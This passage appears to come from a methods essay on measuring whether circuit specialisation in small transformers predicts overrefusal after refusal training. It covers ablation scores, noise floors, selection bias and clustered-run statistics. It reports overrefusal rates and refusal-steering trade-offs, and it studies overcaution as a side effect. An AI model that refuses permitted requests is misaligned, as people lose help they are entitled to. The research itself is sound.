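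Two suitable judges can give different scores and still rank models similarly. *SSP-Bench* scored the same responses to harmful prompts with two safety judges. The average rate of safe responses was 75% with one judge and 96% with the other, and for Llama 3.3 70B the rates were 26% and 86%. But the two rankings of models had a correlation of 0.97. Changing the judge would probably have little effect on a rank correlation across runs, but it could lead to quite different checkpoints being selected when runs are matched at "90% intended refusal".

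Desai and colleagues provide further evidence that two measures can correlate because they use the same judge. Benchmarks that both used a language model as judge ranked the 53 models more similarly than benchmarks that covered the same subject but used different scoring methods.

### Total specialisation

For the copying study's structural measure, the researchers mean-ablate each component in turn and measure the accuracy on each task. Write A_first(c) and A_last(c) for the copy-first and copy-last accuracies when component c is ablated. Total specialisation is then

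S = Σ over components c of |A_first(c) − A_last(c)|

Here is the calculation for one invented two-layer run.

| Ablated component | Copy-first accuracy | Copy-last accuracy | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer attention | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| First-layer feed-forward | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Second-layer attention | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Second-layer feed-forward | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
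| Total specialisation | | | 1.27 |

Without the absolute value, a component that matters for copy-first would cancel one that matters for copy-last, and a model with two cleanly separated routes could score zero. The maximum total is 4 for a two-layer network and 8 for a four-layer one, so scores from networks of different depths are not comparable.

The formula compares accuracies on the two tasks after ablation but ignores the accuracies before it. If an intact model scores 0.99 on one task and 0.95 on the other, every component whose removal changes nothing still contributes 0.04. Comparing the drops in accuracy instead fixes this.

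A harder problem is that a high score can arise in two ways. Ablating the second attention block of an imbalanced model destroys copy-first but leaves copy-last intact. The block may carry the copy-first answer, but the result would be the same if it only signalled which rule applied and the model copied the last symbol by default without that signal. In the second case, the block would serve both tasks and still receive nearly the highest possible score.

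One way to separate these cases would be to replace the block's output with its average over copy-first sequences only. That average preserves the information that the rule is copy-first but removes which symbol to copy. If copy-first accuracy stayed high, the block's role would be to signal the rule.

### The noise floor

Even a run with no specialisation at all gets a positive score, because chance differences between the two accuracies never cancel once the researcher takes absolute values. The study's test set has about 250 sequences per task. When the true accuracy is near 50%, the calculation goes as follows:

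1. The standard error of one accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 250) ≈ 0.032.
2. The standard error of the difference between two independent accuracies is √2 times larger, about 0.045.
3. The average absolute value of a normally distributed error is about 0.80 times its standard error, which gives 0.036.

Chance alone therefore contributes about 0.036 per component, or 0.14 in total for the four components of a two-layer network and 0.29 for the eight components of a four-layer network.

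The floor is lower for components whose removal does little. At accuracies near 99%, step 3 gives only 0.007. The floor is highest in runs where ablation reduces the model to guessing or where the model was already guessing. It is small compared with the score of a strongly specialised run, where one block can contribute 0.97, but it matters for ranking low-scoring runs, because scores of 0.1 and 0.2 may both come from models with no specialisation.

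The remedy is easy to apply in a task like this because researchers can generate as many test sequences as they need. With 10,000 sequences per task, the floor drops to about 0.02 for four components and 0.05 for eight. The remedy is harder to apply to natural language, where a good test set may contain only a few hundred items.

### Redundant components

More test data won't help if the technique gives a misleading picture of the model. For example, in the imbalanced models, the second attention block's specialisation (the gap between the two tasks) is 97 points under ablation, 42 points when its keys are patched, and zero when its keys and values are patched together. These results are compatible because the block is sufficient for copy-last but not necessary.

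It isn't obvious which description should predict overrefusal. Training to refuse can change any component that influences the output, including one the model could do without. When Bruijns and colleagues patched the imbalanced models after refusal training, they could induce refusals through the second attention block's keys and values and also through the feed-forward block. Ablating parts of the pretrained model may therefore make its two tasks look more separate than they are for fine-tuning.

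Redundancy can also hide structure, because two blocks that back each other up both look unimportant when a researcher ablates one at a time. Ablating blocks in pairs would expose this, but it requires testing 6 pairs for four components and 28 for eight. Deeper networks have more blocks that could back each other up, which may partly explain why the correlation was so much weaker at four layers, although nobody has tested this.

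Similar doubts apply to measures based on where a component attends. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, studied four attention heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier researchers had identified by their reliable attention from a verb to its subject. They used 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" fits the flower and "made" fits the bed. At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun.

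The score is 1 if the model treats the true subject as the subject and 0 if it treats the other noun as the subject. It averaged 0.94 before the intervention and 0.72 after. The model still favored the word that fitted the true subject, so these heads can't be its only source of information about the subject.

Timkey and Linzen then compared the four heads with random sets of four other heads. On the word pairs, the random heads had the larger effect in 12.32% of simulations, which misses the usual 5% threshold. On the model's whole distribution over next words, the random heads had the larger effect in only 3.46%, so the evidence that the four heads play a special role is mixed. Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the network may hold the same information, or that the heads mattered earlier in training but no longer do. They tested only one small model and one sentence structure.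 Still, if researchers had trained many copies of GPT-2 Small and counted such heads in each, the count could have varied a lot without much effect on behaviour.

### Other ways to measure structure

Direct logit attribution is attractive for large sweeps because one ordinary pass through the model gives every component's contribution to the right answer. The contributions are continuous, so they don't jump when an answer flips from right to wrong. A specialisation score could use the difference between a component's contributions on the two tasks, divided by the total because the scale of the logits can vary between runs. The method misses indirect contributions, though. In the imbalanced models, the first attention block supplies the copy-last answer, but the method attributes much of it to the second feed-forward block because that block writes to the output.

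Patching recovery in the copying study reflects little besides information about the rule, because the clean and corrupted inputs differ only in their example labels. It can also distinguish a block's keys from its values. But the formula divides by the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy, which is close to zero in a run that never learned to tell the rules apart. Recovery is meaningless for such runs, so a study that uses it has to drop them, while ablation gives every run a score.

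Measuring the angle between task directions requires no intervention, and researchers can track it throughout fine-tuning. In the copying study, the angle clearly separated the two curricula. However, any large component shared by all activations pushes its cosine towards one, regardless of what the tasks have in common.

The steering experiments give a second reason for caution. Most of the 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues extracted from one model had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusal and overrefusal. The choice of direction had more effect on how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing details.

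The angles between directions did matter for removal. Deleting the direction for safety refusals stopped most of those refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. But two directions can look well separated and still have the same effect on overrefusal, at least under steering, though fine-tuning may have different effects.

Bruijns and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the current task from the residual stream. The probe worked well only in the imbalanced models. The balanced models that had learned the rules must also have used information about the task to answer correctly, so a poor probe result means only that a linear classifier couldn't extract that information from the residual stream.

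### How much the analysis choices matter

The circuit that researchers find can depend heavily on many decisions besides the choice of technique. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for automatic methods that score every connection between components and keep the most important ones as the circuit. They tested three models on three standard tasks and compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

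They first kept the method fixed and changed only the data, drawing new datasets at random, with replacement, from the original examples (bootstrapping). The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. Rewording the prompts instead gave 0.799. Some of the variation exists before any circuit is selected. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of a connection varied across inputs with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With a popular fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

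Changing the method had a larger effect. In an instruction-tuned Llama model with about a billion parameters, two variants of one method produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections for a task about comparing years. The variants differed in how they combined scores across examples and in what they substituted for the original activations. The circuits shared 3 of 35 distinct connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so neither was clearly the better account of the model.

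Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also recommend varying the intervention, since the circuits changed with the amount of noise used to corrupt the inputs.

Ablating whole blocks, as in the copying study, should be more stable than this. There are only four or eight components, and no cut-off decides which ones to keep, so small errors don't turn into large differences. But the choice of replacement value and the formula for combining accuracies can still affect the result. When a study has hundreds of runs, the natural check is to compute two or three reasonable versions of the structural measure for every run and see whether they rank the runs similarly.

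### Measurement error and the correlation

Random error in either score weakens a correlation, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. Its size depends on the reliability of each score, meaning the share of its variance across runs that comes from real differences between the runs. Researchers can estimate reliability by measuring every run twice with fresh test sequences and correlating the two sets of scores. The formula is

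observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of S × reliability of Y)

For example, if the reliability were 0.6 for total specialisation and 0.7 for peak overrefusal, the square root of their product would be √0.42 ≈ 0.65. A true correlation of −0.32 would then appear as −0.21, the value in the four-layer networks. These reliabilities are invented. Bruijns and colleagues do not report any.

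The formula can also test an optimistic reading of the four-layer result, that the relationship is as strong as at two layers but obscured by noise. To shrink −0.70 to −0.21, the square root would have to be 0.3, so both scores would need a reliability of about 0.3, with more than two thirds of the variance in each due to error. That seems unlikely from test-set noise alone, given floors of 0.14 and 0.29 on scales that run to 4 and 8, so measurement error probably explains only part of the drop.

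Reliability also depends on which runs the researcher compares. Suppose the error in S has a standard deviation of 0.1. Among runs whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the reliability is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. Among runs that differ only in seed, the true scores might have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the reliability would be 0.5. A within-setting correlation can be weaker than a pooled one just because the same error is larger relative to the differences in true scores.

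Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. This correction assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, which may not hold if both scores come from the same test sequences. When the reliabilities are low, small errors in estimating them change the corrected value greatly, and it can fall outside the range from −1 to 1. Reporting both the observed and corrected correlations is safer.

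Retesting only reveals random error. An ablation score that misses a backup component will miss it again on every fresh test set, so the score's reliability may look excellent. Researchers would only notice the error by ablating components in pairs or by comparing the score with one from a different technique.

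## Choosing which models to train and which to count

Accurate measures of specialisation and overrefusal are of little use unless the runs differ in the right ways. A researcher has to decide which stage of training to repeat with new seeds, which settings to train, and what to do with models that never learned the task. These choices can strengthen or weaken a correlation, create one, or remove it.

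### Which stage gets new seeds

Pretraining one model and fine-tuning it many times with different seeds takes the least compute, but it can't show what the pretrained structure does. Every copy starts from the same weights, so a structural measure taken before fine-tuning has the same value in every run and can't correlate with anything. Measuring the structure after fine-tuning would give different values but bring back the risk of reverse causation.

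This design does show how much the outcome varies when the pretrained structure is fixed. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. Some of that spread comes from chance in which questions were in the test set. After correcting for this, Jordan estimated the real spread at 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger.

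The fine-tuning seed can also determine whether a model generalizes almost perfectly or much less well. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned pretrained image models to judge whether two shapes are identical, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of objects. In one configuration, four of five seeds reached nearly 100% accuracy and the fifth did much worse. In another, only two of five reached nearly 100%.

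In a study of pretrained structure, variation from the fine-tuning seed is noise in the side effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75% of the variance in overrefusal comes from pretraining and 25% from the fine-tuning seed. One fine-tuning per model then gives a reliability of 0.75, and averaging three fine-tunings raises it to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25/3) = 0.9. In the copying study, pretraining takes 120 epochs and fine-tuning takes 3, so three fine-tunings in each direction would take about 15% as much compute as pretraining. It is therefore sensible to give every run its own pretraining seed and, where the budget allows, to repeat the fine-tuning.

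For each setting, Li and colleagues varied two sources of randomness in pretraining, crossing five seeds for the initial weights with three for the order of the data. On the strings that separated the two parentheses rules, both sources mattered about equally, and changing either one could move a model's accuracy by more than 90 points.

When pretraining from scratch is too expensive, a compromise is to reset part of a finished model to random values and train it further. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, did this with the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models, then trained all the weights. They used 80 random resets for each mixture of training data. But the copies share everything the earlier layers had learned, so this method suits questions about structure that forms late in the network.

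### Which settings to sweep

Changing only the random seed may not produce enough variation between runs. Jordan trained the same small image classifier 60,000 times and compared each run's accuracy on two halves of the test set. Runs in the top quarter on one half beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the other half. The fully trained models were almost equally good, and most of the differences in their measured accuracy came from the finite test set.

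Accuracy varies more between random seeds on unfamiliar inputs. Across 1,000 networks trained on photographs, the estimated real spread in accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Overrefusal may also vary more than ordinary accuracy, since it is a by-product that training does not directly control. The split-half comparison can test this in a small pilot study before hundreds of models are trained.

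Varying the settings produces larger differences. Changing one hyperparameter at a time, as Bruijns and colleagues did, takes relatively few runs. In an invented example with five hyperparameters and four values each, it takes 16 settings, or 160 runs with ten seeds per setting. At 20 minutes per run, that is a little over two days on one graphics card. A full grid, which trains every combination, has 1,024 settings and would take about 142 days on the same card.

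The full grid can reveal interactions, where the effect of one hyperparameter depends on another. Li and colleagues trained every combination of three depths, two numbers of attention heads and three strengths of weight decay. Weight decay pushed two-layer models towards the nesting rule, but pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards the counting rule. A researcher who varied weight decay only in two-layer models would have seen a clear effect that did not hold at the other depths.

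The copying study could detect this kind of interaction because it repeated its sweep at four layers. It could not detect an interaction between learning rate and batch size, for example, because no run changed both. Its correlations describe models close to one recipe, so they can't show whether the balanced models that specialised would still have done so if a second hyperparameter had also changed.

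In random sampling, the researcher draws every hyperparameter at random from a chosen range, so all of them vary together and 160 runs can cover the whole space thinly. A regression can then estimate how pairs of hyperparameters interact on average, though there will rarely be enough runs to estimate interactions among three or more. Random combinations are also more likely to include some that don't train at all.

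Each random setting should still get several seeds, for example 32 settings with five seeds each, because a within-setting correlation can't be computed from one run. Even ten seeds give only a rough estimate for a single setting. If ten runs give r = −0.5, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.86 to +0.19. Pooling the within-setting differences from 16 such settings narrows it to roughly −0.61 to −0.37, provided the relationship is the same in all of them.

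The choice of settings also determines which models a finding covers. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers seldom specify which models their findings cover, and that the models available to study are not a representative sample of the possible ones. A sweep at least makes the coverage explicit, because the researcher has to write down the range of each setting.

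### Similar timing, different places

Changing the seed affects some aspects of a model's structure more than others. Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia, a family of open language models with many published checkpoints, using nine seeds at each of four sizes. In every seed, these heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The curves of this attention's strength over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes.

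The location of the heads was much less consistent. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same pattern for heads that help settle a word's meaning. In "marinated lamb", the first word shows that the second refers to meat, and certain heads attend from "lamb" back to "marinated". Across nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model, this attention grew most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. In the main release of the model, disabling two such heads reduced performance more than disabling two other heads in the same layer, so their attention contributes to performance in that release.

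Measuring the structure only in layer 3 would miss it in about half of the models, so the score would correlate weakly with any behaviour that depends on the structure. Averaging the models would show moderate specialisation in both layers, a pattern that few individual models may have. Total specialisation avoids this problem by summing over all components, but it discards the location, which could matter if refusal training changes later layers more than earlier ones.

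### Outcomes that fall into two clusters

Behaviour can also split between seeds. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs formed one group that generalised well and another that generalised poorly, with few in between. The groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous error score, so the split wasn't an artefact of marking each answer right or wrong.

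Their scrambled language models also fell into two groups. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the further training data, some copies of the smaller Qwen model scored near zero on a multiple-choice exam because they hadn't learned the answer format, while others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. When the share was 5%, most copies failed to learn the format, and above 20% all of them learned it. The balanced models in the copying study look similar, since they either learned the rules or kept guessing.

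Clusters can produce a strong correlation by themselves. Suppose a share p of the runs belongs to one cluster and the rest to the other. Within each cluster, specialisation and overrefusal are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. One cluster is d units higher on specialisation and d units lower on overrefusal. The correlation across all runs is then

r = −p(1 − p)d² / (1 + p(1 − p)d²)

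With equal clusters three units apart, r = −2.25/3.25 ≈ −0.69. This is almost exactly the study's figure for two-layer networks, though the same thing may not have happened there. Any two quantities that differ between the clusters will correlate in this way, including many with no bearing on refusal.

The strength of the correlation also depends on how many runs are in each cluster. If the smaller cluster contains only 10% of runs, the same formula gives −0.45. Adding settings in which more models fail can therefore change r a lot without changing how specialisation relates to overrefusal in any model.

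The remedy is to plot the runs before computing anything, then report each cluster's share of the runs and the correlation within it. Zhao and colleagues similarly track the proportion of successful runs separately from how well those runs perform. In their addition task, both measures mostly changed gradually with model size, even where the most common score jumped.

### Keeping the failed runs

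Bruijns and colleagues applied a 90% accuracy filter in their main analyses, which removed 78 of the 100 balanced seeds and none of the imbalanced ones. Whether to filter at all matters a lot, but the exact threshold probably matters little when accuracies cluster near 50% and near 100%.

Keeping the failed models would have strengthened the negative correlation between specialisation and overrefusal. A failed model guesses on both tasks, so removing a component should hurt both about equally, and its specialisation score will probably be low. It also has no ready way to refuse one task without refusing the other, so its overrefusal will tend to be high.

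That correlation would mostly reflect whether the model had learned the tasks at all, because a model that can't distinguish two tasks can't refuse only one of them. The study's hypothesis concerns whether separate circuits protect models that do both tasks well from spillover, so the failed runs can't test it.

### Dropping the failed runs

Removing the failures solves this problem but introduces selection bias, because the curriculum affects whether pretraining succeeds, and success may also depend on other traits that affect overrefusal.

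In the nine invented runs below, specialisation and general competence are unrelated, and both raise pretraining accuracy. In case 1, overrefusal depends only on competence. In case 2, specialisation also reduces it.

| Run | Specialisation | Competence | Accuracy (%) | Passes 90%? | Overrefusal, case 1 (%) | Overrefusal, case 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 80 | no | 30 | 40 |
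| 2 | 1 | 2 | 85 | no | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 90 | yes | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 85 | no | 30 | 35 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 90 | yes | 20 | 25 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 95 | yes | 10 | 15 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 90 | yes | 30 | 30 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 95 | yes | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 100 | yes | 10 | 10 |

| | All nine runs | Six runs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | r = 0 | r = +0.50 |
| Case 2 | r = −0.45 | r = 0 |

The filter creates a correlation in case 1 and hides a real one in case 2, for the same reason. A weakly specialised run passes only if its competence is high, and high competence keeps its overrefusal low. Highly specialised runs pass regardless of competence, so some of them overrefuse a lot.

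The bias can also favour the result a researcher hopes for. Suppose that whatever helps a model pass the filter also makes refusal spread more easily, as the learning rate might. Reversing the effect of competence in case 1 turns the +0.50 into −0.50, which would look like evidence that specialisation prevents overrefusal.

The 22 surviving balanced models may be unusual in ways like these, but nobody has compared them with the failures. Other conditions may leave no survivors, as happened when the researchers drew fresh sequences for every epoch. In a sweep with ten seeds per setting and a 22% pass rate, a balanced setting would have fewer than three survivors about 62% of the time. That is too few for a useful correlation, since one computed from two runs can only be +1 or −1.

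Controlling for accuracy in a regression has the same problem, because it compares runs of similar accuracy, among which low specialisation tends to go with high competence.

### What the sweep seems to have done

It is unclear which runs the study's two correlations include. In the caption to the scatter plots, Bruijns and colleagues write that they plot all runs, but in the appendix on their interpretability methods, they write that they restrict analyses to seeds reaching 90% on both tasks, "as elsewhere in the paper". They don't give the number of runs in either plot.

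The standard formula relating r and p, which treats the runs as independent, gives an estimate of roughly 1,000 runs at two layers and 380 at four. These estimates do not come from the study. The researchers say they repeated all the experiments at four layers, so the two counts should be similar. Either the four-layer sweep was smaller than that description suggests, or many of its runs are missing from the plot.

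The answer affects how to interpret both results. If the two-layer plot includes the failed balanced models, some of the −0.70 correlation probably reflects general competence. If a filter removed many four-layer runs, it may have contributed to the weak −0.21 correlation. Publishing one row per run, with its setting, seed, accuracy and both scores, would let readers compute the correlations with or without those runs.

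The best solution is to train in settings where few runs fail. Bruijns and colleagues report that balanced models also generalise consistently at some hyperparameter values, particularly some learning rates. A sweep confined to such settings would need no filter. Li and colleagues did not need one, since all 270 of their models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. Those models still followed different rules on unfamiliar strings, so high accuracy does not guarantee that the runs have learned the same thing.

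When failures are unavoidable, researchers can report the correlation with and without them. Training extra seeds until enough models pass improves precision but does not reduce the bias, because the models are still selected in the same way. At the balanced pass rate, getting 100 passing models would take about 455 runs, or a little over six days on one card.

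## Testing whether the correlation could be chance

The copying study's p-values are 1 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ at two layers and 3 × 10⁻⁵ at four. The standard test for such p-values assumes that the runs are independent. Dropping that assumption hardly matters for the two-layer result, but the four-layer result might no longer be significant.

### The t-test, forwards and backwards

The usual test turns a correlation into a t statistic, which is the correlation divided by its standard error:

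t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

If S and Y are unrelated, the runs are independent, and the scores are roughly normal, then t follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of runs. This distribution gives the p-value.

For the five invented runs used earlier to introduce correlation, the t-test gives t = −2.67 and p ≈ 0.08, whereas counting all 120 orders gave p = 0.12. With so few runs, the t-test's result depends on its assumption that scores are normally distributed. The two methods usually agree closely when there are hundreds of runs.

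The formula also works backwards. Given r and p, a reader can look up the t that produces that p and solve for the number of runs:

n = 2 + t² × (1 − r²) / r²

For the four-layer networks, p = 3 × 10⁻⁵ corresponds to t ≈ 4.2, so the number of runs is n ≈ 2 + 17.64 × 0.956 / 0.044 ≈ 385. For the two-layer networks, t ≈ 31.35 and n ≈ 2 + 983 × 0.51 / 0.49 ≈ 1,025. The two-layer p-value is so small that t depends noticeably on n, so the two have to be solved together. A normal approximation would give only about 720 runs.

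These reconstructed counts refine the earlier estimates of roughly 1,000 and 380. Because Bruijns and colleagues round r and p, anything from about 1,005 to 1,045 runs at two layers, or 365 to 415 at four, would fit. With ten seeds per setting, that is roughly 102 settings at two layers and 38 at four, if each curriculum with each hyperparameter value counts as one setting. There may be fewer settings at four layers because fewer hyperparameters were varied. The caption of the two-layer specialisation chart lists all five, but the four-layer caption lists only learning rate, batch size and weight decay.

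The p-value depends on the number of runs as well as the strength of the relationship. A correlation of −0.21 has a p-value of about 0.14 with 51 runs, 3 × 10⁻⁵ with 385 and 10⁻¹¹ with 1,025. In all three cases, a straight line accounts for about 4% of the variance in overrefusal. Predicting a four-layer model's overrefusal from its specialisation, instead of always guessing the average, would shrink the typical error by only about 2%. For two-layer models, the reduction is 29%.

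### Why ten seeds count for less than ten runs

Two runs from one setting differ only in their seed, so they will often have similar specialisation and overrefusal. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a 2026 guide for computing researchers, uses the term pseudoreplication for counting such related observations as if they were independent. It recommends finding the level at which the experimental conditions are independently redrawn and counting units at that level.

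In the copying study, the unit of analysis depends on the question. A claim about one recipe concerns models trained with different seeds, so each seed is a unit. The pooled correlation mostly compares recipes, so the number of settings limits how much it can show. Repeated checkpoints from a single run are even less independent, which is also a problem in the experiments on forgetting and LoRA (a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute).

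The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike the runs within a setting are. It is calculated in the same way as reliability, as the share of a score's variance that lies between settings rather than between seeds of the same setting. An ICC of 1 means every seed in a setting gives the same score, and 0 means the setting makes no difference to the score.

With m seeds per setting, the variance of a chance correlation grows by approximately this factor:

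inflation factor = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC of S × ICC of Y

Dividing the actual number of runs by the factor gives the effective number of runs. If both ICCs are 1, ten seeds produce ten copies of one data point, so the factor is 10 and 1,000 runs count as 100. If either ICC is zero, the factor is 1 and the effective number of runs equals the actual number.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) gives this factor for regression slopes. It is exact when every group is the same size and S is constant within each group, and approximate otherwise. One example in the paper is a regression of earnings on characteristics of US states, with 18,946 workers in 49 states. The correlation between the errors of workers in the same state was only 0.032, but with 387 workers per state the factor was still 13.3, so the correct standard errors were 3.7 times the naive ones.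 Sweeps have much smaller groups, but probably much higher ICCs.

### What happens to the two correlations

Bruijns and colleagues do not report either ICC. If the ICC were 0.9 for total specialisation and 0.8 for peak overrefusal, the factor with ten seeds per setting would be 1 + 9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 7.48.

The 1,025 two-layer runs are then equivalent to 137 independent ones, and the p-value rises from 10⁻¹⁵¹ to about 2 × 10⁻²¹. Even in the worst case, with both ICCs equal to 1, it would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the two-layer correlation is not due to chance. At four layers, the 385 runs are equivalent to about 51 independent ones, and the p-value rises to 0.14.

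| Assumed ICC of S | Assumed ICC of Y | Inflation factor | Effective four-layer runs | p at four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 385 | 0.00003 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.25 | 118 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 5.41 | 71 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 7.48 | 51 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 38 | 0.20 |

The four-layer result stops being significant at the 5% level when the product of the ICCs exceeds about 0.375, for example when both are 0.61. It is hard to guess whether the product exceeds that value in this study. Hyperparameters such as the learning rate can have large effects on both scores, which would raise the ICCs. But results varied widely across seeds of the imbalanced curriculum in the patching experiments, and a balanced setting can contain both successful and failed models, which would lower them. The appendix charts the mean and standard error of each component's specialisation for each setting,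 but calculating the ICC of the total requires the individual runs.

A confidence interval supports the same conclusion and gives a range for the size of the correlation. The standard method converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3), computes the interval for z, and converts its ends back to r. For r = −0.21 and 51 effective runs, z is −0.213 with a standard error of 0.144. The 95% interval for z runs from −0.495 to +0.068, which converts to −0.46 to +0.07 for r.

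| Networks | r | 95% interval, runs treated as independent | 95% interval, factor of 7.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer | −0.70 | −0.73 to −0.67 | −0.78 to −0.60 |
| Four-layer | −0.21 | −0.30 to −0.11 | −0.46 to +0.07 |

The adjusted intervals are rougher than the adjusted p-values. Strictly, the factor should use the ICC of the regression's errors, the part of Y that S does not predict. If S and Y are unrelated, the errors are as clustered as Y, so the ICC of Y is right for the p-values, which assume no relationship. If the correlation is strong, some of the clustering in Y comes from S, and the errors may be less clustered than Y.

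The problem is worse when settings have different numbers of runs. In that case, Cameron and Miller replace m − 1 with the average number of runs per setting, minus one, plus the variance of those numbers divided by their average. If an accuracy filter leaves ten runs in half of the settings and two in the other half, the average is six, but the multiplier is 7.67 rather than 5. With the ICCs assumed above, the factor is then 6.5 rather than 4.6.

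The settings may not be fully independent either. In a sweep that changes one hyperparameter at a time, most settings differ from the baseline in only one respect, so treating them as independent probably still overstates the evidence somewhat. The baseline belongs to every slice of the sweep, but its runs should enter the correlation only once.

Clustering can also make the ordinary formula overstate the variance. *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?*, a 2026 paper on regression, simulates 40 groups of ten with an error ICC of 0.771. For a predictor that is constant within groups, the true variance is 7.94 times the ordinary formula's estimate. For one that varies only within groups, it is 0.229 times the estimate, an overstatement of about fourfold. Both factors come from the same equation. A predictor with no variation between groups of ten has an ICC of −1/9, and 1 + 9 × (−1/9) × 0.771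 = 0.229. A sweep with few settings and many seeds can therefore be weak evidence about differences between settings but strong evidence about differences within them.

### Four procedures that allow for the dependence

The inflation factor is useful for judging a published result, but a researcher who has the data can test the correlation without assuming any ICCs. The four procedures below do not all test the same hypothesis, so one may give a significant result when another does not.

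The simplest is to average by setting:

1. Average S and Y over the seeds of each setting.
2. Correlate the averages, with one point per setting.
3. Apply the ordinary t-test, with n equal to the number of settings.

Correlating the setting averages tests whether settings that produce more specialised models on average also produce less overrefusal on average. With 38 settings, the correlation must be at least 0.32 in magnitude to reach p < 0.05. Averaging removes most of the seed noise, so the correlation between averages is often stronger than the correlation between runs. If the four-layer association came entirely from differences between settings, and the ICCs were 0.9 and 0.8, the averages would correlate at about −0.24 with p ≈ 0.14, which agrees with the inflation factor. This test does not measure how specialisation and overrefusal are related among individual models within a setting.

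Bootstrapping whole settings leaves the original correlation unchanged but gives it a more realistic confidence interval. The researcher draws settings at random with replacement, as many as in the original data, and keeps every run from each setting drawn. They then recompute r and repeat the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the r values forms the interval. If it excludes zero, the pooled correlation is probably not an accident of which settings were in the sweep.

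Resampling individual runs would repeat the t-test's mistake. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, a 2026 study of models trained on long records of people and households, shows how much the choice of what to resample can matter. In one comparison, the difference was +0.0037. When the researchers averaged their five seeds and resampled only the households, the interval was +0.0004 to +0.0075. When they also resampled the seeds, the interval widened to −0.0031 to +0.0128, which includes zero, and they reported no effect.

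MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, call this kind of resampling the pairs cluster bootstrap. For linear regression they usually prefer the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps the predictors fixed and randomly flips the signs of the errors, one whole group at a time. A researcher who expresses the relationship as a slope rather than a correlation can use either method.

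Permuting within settings tests something narrower:

1. Subtract each setting's average from the S and Y scores of its runs.
2. Correlate the remainders across all runs.
3. Shuffle the Y scores among the seeds of each setting, never between settings, and correlate again.
4. Repeat step 3 several thousand times and find how often the shuffled correlation is at least as strong as the real one.

The null hypothesis is that S and Y are unrelated among models that differ only in seed, so differences between settings cannot produce a significant result. If step 1 did not subtract the averages, those differences would remain after every shuffle, and the shuffled correlations would cluster around a value that may be far from zero.

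Shuffling also needs enough possible arrangements to produce a small p-value. In a paired comparison with five seeds, only 32 sign patterns are possible, so a two-sided signed-rank test cannot give a p-value below 2/32, or 0.0625. Ten seeds in each of 38 settings provide far more arrangements than the test needs.

A mixed-effects model estimates both kinds of relationship in one regression:

Y = a + b₁ × (S − setting's average S) + b₂ × (setting's average S) + setting effect + run effect

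The setting effect is a random shift shared by every seed in a setting, and the run effect is what remains. Testing b₁ = 0 checks for a relationship among runs within a setting, and testing b₂ = 0 checks for one across setting averages. The simpler model many researchers would fit, with one slope for S, blends the two relationships. It also assumes the setting effect is unrelated to S, which is doubtful when hyperparameters change both.

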